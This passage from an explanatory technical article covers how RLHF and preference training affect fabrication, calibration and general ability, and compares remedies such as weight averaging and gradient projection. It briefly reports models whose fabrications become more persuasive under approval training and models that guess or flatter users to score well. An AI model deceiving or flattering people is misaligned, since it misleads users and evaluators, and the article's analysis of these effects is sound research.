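The team also looked at closed tasks, such as summarising a text, where an answer should contain only information from the source. InstructGPT invented information in 21% of its answers to customers' prompts of this kind, compared with 41% for GPT-3. These figures reflect the whole training process, including the demonstrations, so preference data can account for only part of the improvement.

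Training for approval reduced fabrication in closed tasks, where contractors had the source at hand and could look for each claim in it. In Wen and colleagues' experiment, readers had a source but no time to read it, and the same kind of training made fabrication more persuasive. The effect therefore depends on whether judges can check an answer with the time, knowledge and tools they have, which is why some developers give them critiques to work with. But being able to check isn't always enough, because users who rate answers to their own questions may share the mistake or enjoy being told that they are right.

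### What happens to confidence

A model's confidence can mean the probability it assigns to an answer or a number it states in its response. Researchers usually measure miscalibration with the expected calibration error. They group answers by confidence, find the gap between average confidence and accuracy in each group, and average the gaps, weighted by group size. A model that is always 95% confident and right 70% of the time has an expected calibration error of 0.25.

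The best-known evidence is in OpenAI's report on GPT-4, which compares the model's calibration before and after alignment. *Calibration as a First-Class Criterion in LLM Evaluation* (2026) summarises the evidence as showing that base models are reasonably well calibrated on multiple-choice questions, and that instruction tuning and RLHF make them less so even when accuracy improves. Calibration also differs greatly between models. On medical exam questions, *Capabilities of GPT-4 on Medical Challenge Problems* (2023) found that when GPT-4 gave its answers an average probability of 0.96, 93% of them were right. At a similar probability, only 55% of GPT-3.5's answers were right.

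*Trained on Tokens, Calibrated on Concepts* (2025) compares the 7-billion-parameter Mistral base model with one version after supervised fine-tuning and another after both supervised fine-tuning and DPO. The DPO model was significantly miscalibrated, while the other two were better calibrated. So the harm to calibration here came from preference training, although supervised fine-tuning often did more harm to variety and to other tasks. The comparison covers only one family of models, but we would expect this result because next-token training pulls a model's probabilities towards the true frequencies and the DPO loss doesn't.

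RLHF can ruin calibration even when the reward is never wrong, so better judges would not prevent this. Suppose 100 questions look alike to a model, each has possible answers A and B, and A is right for 70 of them. A calibrated model gives A a probability of 70% every time. If a correct answer earns 1 and a wrong one 0, A earns 0.7 on average and B earns 0.3, so at β = 0.1 the RLHF optimum gives A a probability of 99%. The share of correct answers rises from 58% to 70% because the model almost always picks the likelier answer, but it now gives a probability of 99% to an answer that is right 70% of the time.

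Judges who favour a confident tone make a model's confidence even less reliable. So do many benchmarks, as *Calibration as a First-Class Criterion in LLM Evaluation* points out, citing a 2025 paper by Kalai and colleagues. These benchmarks score "I don't know" as zero, the same as a wrong answer, so a model with a 20% chance of guessing right scores higher on average by guessing.

Developers can repair much of the damage to calibration afterwards. *Restoring Calibration for Aligned Large Language Models* (2025) reports a calibration error of 0.195 for a model trained with DPO. Temperature scaling, which divides the model's raw scores by one fitted number, reduced the error to 0.113, and further fine-tuning with a calibration term reduced it to 0.024. Training on the calibration term alone also brought the error close to zero, but accuracy fell to 25% because the model was guessing. *Unlocking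 the Pre-Trained Model as a Dual-Alignment Calibrator for Post-Trained LLMs* (2026) describes a method that uses the base model to correct the aligned model's confidence without changing any parameters.

A model's confidence can closely match its accuracy on average and still barely distinguish its right answers from its wrong ones. *Assessing and Mitigating Miscalibration in LLM-Based Social Science Measurement* (2026) reports an example from GPT-5-mini on a task about humour. A simple statistical correction reduced the calibration error of the model's stated confidence from 0.329 to 0.031. The Brier score, which is the average squared difference between confidence and the outcome (1 if right, 0 if wrong), fell only from 0.337 to 0.235, slightly better than the 0.25 that stating 50% every time would score.

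*Calibration Collapse Under Sycophancy Fine-Tuning* (2026) suggests changing the reward during training by subtracting the absolute difference between confidence and outcome, but that penalty favours overconfidence. If a model is right 70% of the time, its average penalty is 0.42 when it reports 70% confidence and only 0.30 when it reports 100%. With squared differences, the average penalties are 0.21 and 0.30, so the model does better by reporting the accurate figure.

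*Think Through Uncertainty* (2026) argues that even rewards based on the Brier score work poorly with GRPO, because a model's answers to the same question contain different claims, and these differences mask the effect of confidence. The paper instead builds preference pairs by correcting the confidence attached to each claim, lowering it for false claims and raising it for true ones. Preference data can therefore improve calibration as well as damage it, but improving it this way requires someone to establish which claims are true.

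## How can the losses be reduced?

Developers can reduce the losses by changing the training objective, the gradient steps, the data or the weights after training, or by using human preferences during pretraining. Most of these remedies weaken alignment somewhat, require more computing, or both. Prompting has smaller drawbacks, and asking a model for several answers with their probabilities recovers much of its variety, but some losses remain even with a good prompt.

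### Mixing in pretraining text

Ouyang and colleagues added a term to the RLHF objective for InstructGPT:

E[r(x,y)] − β · KL(π ‖ π_SFT) + γ · E_pretrain[log π(x)]

The last average is over passages from GPT-3's pretraining text, so the new term is the ordinary next-token objective with weight γ. The team set γ to 27.8 and used eight passages for every answer the model wrote. The table shows how much of the score lost under PPO this change recovered in the 175-billion-parameter model, with 100% meaning a return to GPT-3's score.

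| Test | Score with pretraining text | Loss recovered | Loss recovered, with examples in the prompt |
|---|---|---|---|
| SQuADv2 | 59.9 | 78% | all |
| DROP | 15.2 | 15% | 74% |
| QuAC | 41.6 | 88% | all |
| French to English | 34.3 | 69% | 76% |
| HellaSwag | 80.7 | all | all |

DROP scores recovered little without examples in the prompt, the same pattern as after supervised fine-tuning. Translation scores stayed about three to five points below GPT-3's with or without examples.

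Contractors liked the answers about as much as before, but training took twice as long. With four passages per answer, the model often got worse during training at predicting pretraining text. Preliminary results looked better with 32 passages per answer, but training took several times as long.

The added text also made the models less truthful. On TruthfulQA, the largest model's share of true answers fell from 75.5% with plain PPO to 71.2%. The 1.3-billion-parameter model's share fell from 54.6% to 29.7%, slightly below GPT-3's 31.2%. This is probably because pretraining text contains the misconceptions that TruthfulQA tests for, and the new term trains the model to predict them.

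### Why a stronger KL penalty isn't enough

The KL penalty already keeps a model near its starting point, so a simpler remedy would be to raise its coefficient, β. Ouyang and colleagues tried this on the 1.3-billion-parameter model, with GPT-3 as the reference. Even at β = 2, a hundred times the usual value, scores on DROP and SQuADv2 didn't fully recover, and the reward fell sharply. By contrast, a γ of 20 or more restored both scores and reduced the reward only slightly.

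The KL penalty averages over the model's own answers to the training prompts, so if few prompts ask for a translation, the penalty barely increases when the model gets worse at translating. The pretraining term averages over human-written text on many subjects, so it can penalize losses in abilities that the training prompts rarely use.

The penalty is still needed for alignment. Human ratings were best with β around 0.01 to 0.02, and poor at both 0 and 2.

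### Averaging the weights

Model averaging takes place after training. If θ_0 stands for the model's parameters before RLHF and θ for those after it, the averaged model is

(1 − α)θ_0 + αθ

A developer can reduce the losses by taking a weighted average of each parameter's values before and after RLHF, where α is the weight on the value after RLHF. At α = 0.2, a parameter that RLHF moved from 1.0 to 1.5 becomes 1.1. The developer needs no pretraining text and can try many values of α without training again.

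Lin and colleagues compared averaging with several other remedies on OpenLLaMA-3B, including stopping early, penalising changes to the parameters, and low-rank adaptation (LoRA), which trains only small added matrices. All of them reduced the losses but also lowered the reward. For a given reward, averaging preserved more of the model's other abilities than nearly all the other remedies. It also beat a stronger KL penalty with PPO.

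Their explanation is that a model relies on many weak features of the text, each of which sometimes fails. Two models trained differently use partly different features, which are less likely to fail together, so averaging the models gives a more robust one. Averaging should help most in layers where old and new tasks can use the same features. These are probably the early layers, since every task needs good representations of words. When the researchers averaged only the first 8 of the model's 26 layers, both the reward and the scores on other tasks improved.

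They therefore developed a version with separate ratios for the early, middle and late layers. They kept the mean of the three ratios at a chosen α and chose the combination that made about 2,000 of the RLHF model's high-reward answers most probable. This did better than a single ratio. Using six or nine groups of layers did slightly worse than using three, probably because of overfitting.

With α = 0.2, the method raised the AlpacaEval win rate of Zephyr-7B-β, a model trained with DPO, from 8.1% to 9.3%. Its reading comprehension score rose from 37.5 to 38.9 and its translation score from 36.6 to 37.2. A second Zephyr model gained 0.2 points in win rate and 1.3 in reading comprehension. These improvements are small, but they came without reducing alignment.

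Developers should check whether α is the share of the trained model or the original model before copying this setting. By the formula, α = 0.2 keeps only a fifth of the change from training, yet the averaged model won more often than the fully trained one and differed little from it on the other tests. These results would be less surprising if 0.2 were the share of the original model.

Lin and colleagues also compared averaging with mixing in pretraining text. They used up to four times as much of OpenLLaMA's public pretraining text as RLHF data. This worked better than averaging for reading comprehension but worse for common sense and translation. They suggest that the sample, 1.6 billion tokens or about 0.13% of the pretraining text, was too small to cover every ability.

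The result doesn't show that averaging would have beaten OpenAI's version. Lin and colleagues adjusted the weight of the pretraining text only by changing how much of it they used. OpenAI used twice as many pretraining passages per model answer as they did, and also multiplied the gradient from those passages by 27.8.

### When does averaging fail?

Harmon and colleagues found that averaging a model with the checkpoint it started from didn't reliably reduce forgetting. They tested three 7-billion-parameter models. Mixing in even a small share of the starting checkpoint made Qwen2.5-Coder perform worse and OpenThinker3, a reasoning model, much worse. The earlier OpenThinker-7B improved slightly overall but also lost a moderate share of its correct answers.

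The researchers suggest two reasons. They merged only two checkpoints, whereas earlier work often merged eight or more, and their checkpoints may have been further apart. Lin and colleagues also merged two, so the number of checkpoints can't explain why the two studies disagree.

Distance is a more plausible explanation. Qwen2.5-Coder had been further pretrained on a very large collection of code, while OpenLLaMA-3B had only been trained on one preference dataset after instruction tuning. A made-up model whose output is the product of two parameters shows why distance matters. The settings (2, 1) and (1, 2) both give 2, and their average, (1.5, 1.5), gives 2.25. The settings (4, 0.5) and (0.5, 4) also give 2, but they are farther apart, and their average, (2.25, 2.25), gives 5.06.

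The studies also measured different things. Lin and colleagues measured average scores on tasks that RLHF had harmed. Harmon and colleagues mainly compared the merged model with the trained one, and counted a question as forgotten if only the trained model answered it correctly. A merged model can do badly on this measure even if it recovers some of the original model's answers. A fairer test would merge models at several distances from their starting points, and count both the old answers recovered and the new ones lost.

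### Removing the harmful part of each gradient

Averaging undoes part of every change, harmful or not. Gradient projection alters each training step and is meant to prevent only the harmful changes. *Safety Alignment as Continual Learning* (Sun, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) applies it to safety training.

They first compute the gradient of the model's loss on a small set of general examples. For a small enough change to the parameters, Δθ, the general loss changes by the dot product of that gradient with Δθ. If the two are at right angles, the loss stays the same. The method therefore removes from each safety gradient the part that lies along the general gradient:

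g′ = g − (g · u)u

Here g is the safety gradient, and u is the general gradient scaled to length 1. If there are several general gradients, the method first converts them into perpendicular directions and then removes the part of g along each one.

In a made-up model with two parameters, the general gradient is (1, 1) and the safety gradient is (1, −3). Training moves the parameters against the safety gradient with a step size of 0.1.

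| | Ordinary step | Projected step |
|---|---|---|
| Gradient used | (1, −3) | (2, −2) |
| Change in parameters | (−0.1, +0.3) | (−0.2, +0.2) |
| Change in general loss | +0.2 | 0 |
| Change in safety loss | −1.0 | −0.8 |

The projected step does not raise the general loss and still makes 80% of the progress on safety. The more the two gradients overlap, the more progress it loses. The method also removes overlap that would have helped. If the safety gradient were (3, 1), an ordinary step would lower the general loss by 0.4, but the projected step would not.

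Sun and colleagues used two general gradients, one from about 200 examples of helpful answers and one from about 200 examples of truthful answers. They recomputed both every 5 steps for DPO and every 30 steps for supervised fine-tuning, because the gradients change as the model does. When they kept the original gradients throughout, the method did little for factual accuracy.

The table shows results for Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct after supervised fine-tuning and then DPO on safety data. StrongReject tests whether a model refuses harmful requests, and SimpleQA consists of hard factual questions. Higher scores are better throughout.

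| Training | StrongReject | SimpleQA | MMLU | IFEval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 44.8 | 3.3 | 73.5 | 64.3 |
| Safety training | 95.5 | 0.5 | 72.1 | 51.9 |
| With averaging | 73.4 | 1.6 | 72.9 | 60.4 |
| With LoRA | 100.0 | 0.0 | 64.8 | 29.4 |
| With general data mixed in | 73.2 | 3.5 | 70.9 | 56.9 |
| With gradient projection | 97.1 | 3.0 | 70.6 | 64.0 |

Projection restored nearly all of the model's ability to follow instructions without making it less safe on StrongReject. Averaging and general data also helped, but lost much of the safety gain. The general data consisted of 10,000 instruction-tuning examples, so this doesn't test OpenAI's method, which uses pretraining text. Projection also led to a lower MMLU score than plain safety training did.

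With Llama 3.1 8B, projection reduced safety more clearly. It raised the IFEval score from 43.3 to 57.7, compared with 67.3 before safety training, but lowered the StrongReject score from 99.9 to 94.5 and the score on WildChat, another safety test, from 59.4 to 45.8.

The paper's headline figure exaggerates the benefit of projection. For Qwen, the paper reports an average gain of 42.7% with projection and 34.0% without. These figures match the mean percentage change from the original model over ten tests. About 86% of the difference between them comes from SimpleQA, where the score went from 0.5 to 3.0 out of 100. The improvement in following instructions is better evidence for the method.

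Supervised fine-tuning took 1 hour 49 minutes without any remedy, 2 hours 56 minutes with projection, and 4 hours 5 minutes with general data. Projection protects only the abilities that its examples represent. With DPO, the SimpleQA score was 1.9 when the researchers used only helpful examples and 3.4 when they also used truthful ones.

### Choosing and ordering the training data

Some preference pairs may do more damage than others. Kim, Lian and colleagues (2026), in *Preference Data Selection for Mitigating the Alignment Tax in Large Language Models*, therefore give each pair a risk score and train with DPO on the low-risk ones. The score combines three features:

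- the difference in average log-probability per token between the two answers, under the model before alignment
- the difference in their lengths
- how similar the words in the pair are to those in general training data

A model has little to learn from a pair if it already gives the preferred answer a much higher probability than the rejected one. DPO still gives such a pair as much weight as any other at the start of training, because its loss depends only on how the model's probabilities have changed from the reference model's. If the model strongly favours the rejected answer instead, reversing that preference takes a large change to the model.

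When two answers differ in length, DPO can reduce its loss without the model learning which answer is better. For example, if the preferred answer has 300 tokens and the rejected one has 100, training might raise the log-probability of every token in both by the same 0.05. The gap between the answers' total log-probabilities then grows by 15 − 5 = 10, and with β at 0.1 the predicted preference for the longer answer rises from 50% to 73%.

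Kim and colleagues tested each feature by sorting the pairs into groups and training on each group separately. General scores fell by 0.08 points in the group with the smallest differences in log-probability, and the loss grew steadily across the groups, reaching 0.84 points in the fourth. Training on either the first or the fourth group improved the model's ability to identify preferred answers by 3.33 points. Losses were also smaller for pairs of similar length, at 0.38 points in the group with the smallest length differences and 1.35 in the fourth.

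The gain in alignment shrank as similarity to general data increased, from 3.8 points in the least similar group to 2.6 in the fourth, but forgetting showed no clear pattern. This is evidence against the researchers' argument that similar text does more harm because its gradients interfere with existing abilities. The gain may have shrunk because the model has less to learn from similar text.

Their measure of alignment is the share of test pairs in which the model gives the preferred answer a higher probability than the rejected one. A model can improve on this measure without writing better answers. Leaving out the pairs on which the model is most wrong could also leave its worst errors uncorrected, so the method needs testing on the answers that models write.

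Developers can also change the order of the data. Curri-DPO, a 2024 method, starts with pairs whose answers differ clearly in quality and moves on to closer ones. It aims to improve alignment, and better alignment scores alone don't show that it protects other abilities. Fernando and colleagues address forgetting more directly by combining the objectives of supervised fine-tuning and DPO during training instead of running one after the other.

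Another option is to have the model rewrite the training answers in its own words. *Self-Distillation Bridges Distribution Gap in Language Model Fine-Tuning* (2024) did this with Llama 2 Chat, which then forgot less than with ordinary fine-tuning and learned the new tasks about as well. This might also work for safety examples. In the experiment where training on short refusals halved a reasoning model's accuracy, the model could have written its own refusals with its usual reasoning, so that training wouldn't teach it to cut its reasoning short.

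### Training on the model's own answers

On-policy methods such as PPO and GRPO train a model on answers it has just written. They might do less damage, as a made-up question with two right answers, A and B, illustrates. The model is usually wrong, but it often gives A and rarely gives B.

| Answer | Before training | After reinforcing its own right answers | After fine-tuning on demonstrations of B |
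|---|---|---|---|
| A (right) | 30% | 97% | 0% |
| B (right) | 1% | 3% | 100% |
| C (wrong) | 69% | 0% | 0% |
| KL divergence from the original | 0 | 1.17 | 4.61 |

Both trained models are always right, but the one trained on demonstrations has moved much further from the original model. A model that keeps only the right answers, in their original proportions, has a KL divergence of −ln 0.31, or 1.17, from the original, the smallest possible for any model that is always right. Reinforcement learning needn't reach exactly this solution, but it tends to end up close because it can only reinforce answers the model already writes.

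In *RL's Razor*, Shenfeld and colleagues trained a small Qwen model on mathematics, science questions and tool use, by reinforcement learning and by supervised fine-tuning. At similar accuracy on the new task, the models trained by reinforcement learning had lost less of their earlier ability. The researchers then used a small network that classified pictures of digits as even or odd. Any even digit was an acceptable label for an even picture, so many solutions were equally accurate. Supervised fine-tuning on the labels with the smallest KL divergence caused less forgetting than reinforcement learning did. The advantage of reinforcement learning therefore seems to come from which solution the model learns, and supervised fine-tuning can gain the same advantage.

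*Retaining by Doing* varied parts of the reinforcement learning algorithm to find out why it causes less forgetting than supervised fine-tuning. The difference didn't depend on the KL penalty or on how the algorithm calculated advantages, so the likely cause is that the model trains on its own answers. Those answers didn't have to come from the latest version of the model. Supervised fine-tuning also caused less forgetting when the model wrote new training answers at the start of each pass through the data, which takes less compute than full reinforcement learning.

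On-policy training doesn't guarantee small losses. InstructGPT's PPO stage used the model's own answers and a KL penalty, yet it seriously damaged reading comprehension and translation. One difference from training on questions with checkable answers is the reward. On those questions, the model has little left to gain once it is always right. With a learned reward model, some other answer can usually score a little higher, so training keeps changing the model. KL divergence is also only fairly loosely linked to forgetting, so the distance from the original model can't fully explain the losses.

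The main drawbacks are that generating new answers takes computing power and that the model has difficulty learning anything it never gets right by itself. Demonstrations or feedback can help with the second problem, but they may move the model further from where it started.

### Using preferences during pretraining

Developers can also use preferences during pretraining. In *Pretraining Language Models with Human Preferences*, Korbak, Shi and colleagues (2023) automatically scored pretraining text for offensive language, personal information or badly formatted code. Conditional training was the best of the objectives they tested. It works like conditional fine-tuning but puts the good and bad markers in the pretraining text.

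In principle, this costs nothing in prediction. The model still learns from all the text, and its probability for a text y without a marker can be recovered as

p(y) = p(good) · p(y|good) + p(bad) · p(y|bad)

Suppose 10% of the text is bad, and a phrase has a probability of 1% after the good marker and 20% after the bad one. Its overall probability is 0.9 × 1% + 0.1 × 20% = 2.9%. A model not trained on the bad text could not work out this figure.

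Korbak and colleagues checked general ability by estimating how far each model's distribution was from that of GPT-3, a much stronger model, and by testing the models on language-understanding tasks after fine-tuning. Conditional training kept performance close to that of ordinary pretraining and cut unwanted content by up to a factor of ten. It also worked better than ordinary pretraining followed by fine-tuning on the same feedback.

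However, the models had only about 124 million parameters, and simple programs supplied the preferences instead of people. Avoiding offensive text is also much easier than giving a helpful answer, so such a model would still need further training to become an assistant. The biggest practical drawback is that a developer who changes the rules may have to pretrain again.

*Safety Pretraining* (Maini, Goyal and colleagues, 2025) applied a similar idea to larger models. The researchers marked harmful passages in the pretraining text, rewrote some of them to be safer, and added examples of refusals. The share of attacks that succeeded fell from 38.8% to 8.4%, with no loss on the general tests. Because they made several changes at once, the result doesn't show how much the markers contributed.

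### Keeping the base model

A developer can also accept the losses in the aligned model and keep the base model for tasks that need it, such as predicting what people will write or producing varied drafts for the aligned model to choose from. Kang and colleagues built such a pair of models to simulate conversations. The developer can then align the first model as strongly as they want, because the base model stays unchanged.

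Keeping a second model takes extra memory, and the developer must decide which model handles each request. LoRA reduces the extra memory because it leaves the original weights unchanged. The developer can store one large model with a small set of added matrices, and switch these off to get the base model back exactly. LoRA did badly in the safety experiment above, but those losses occur only while the added matrices are in use.

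Using two models doesn't help with a task that needs both kinds of ability at once. A user who wants a careful, polite answer about a long document needs the aligned model to read well, so the other remedies still matter.

The studies behind these remedies used different models and tests, so the table below doesn't rank them.

| Remedy | What it needs | Measured benefit | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|
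| Mixing in pretraining text | The original text | Most of InstructGPT's losses recovered, except on DROP without examples | Twice the training time; fewer true answers |
| Stronger KL penalty | A reference model | Partial recovery | Large fall in reward |
| Averaging weights | The models before and after training | Better trade-off than most alternatives for OpenLLaMA; unreliable for heavily trained models | Often some alignment |
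| Gradient projection | A few hundred general examples | Instruction following nearly restored for Qwen, partly for Llama | About 60% more training time; some safety for Llama |
| Selecting preference pairs | Scores for each pair | Less forgetting with small differences in probability or length | Possibly the most instructive pairs |
| Training on the model's own answers | A reward or a way to check answers | Less forgetting at similar accuracy | More computing; little help with tasks the model always fails |
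| Preferences during pretraining | A new pretraining run | Up to ten times less unwanted content, with similar general ability | Very expensive to change later |
| Keeping the base model | Storage for both models | The base model's abilities stay intact | A choice of model for each request |
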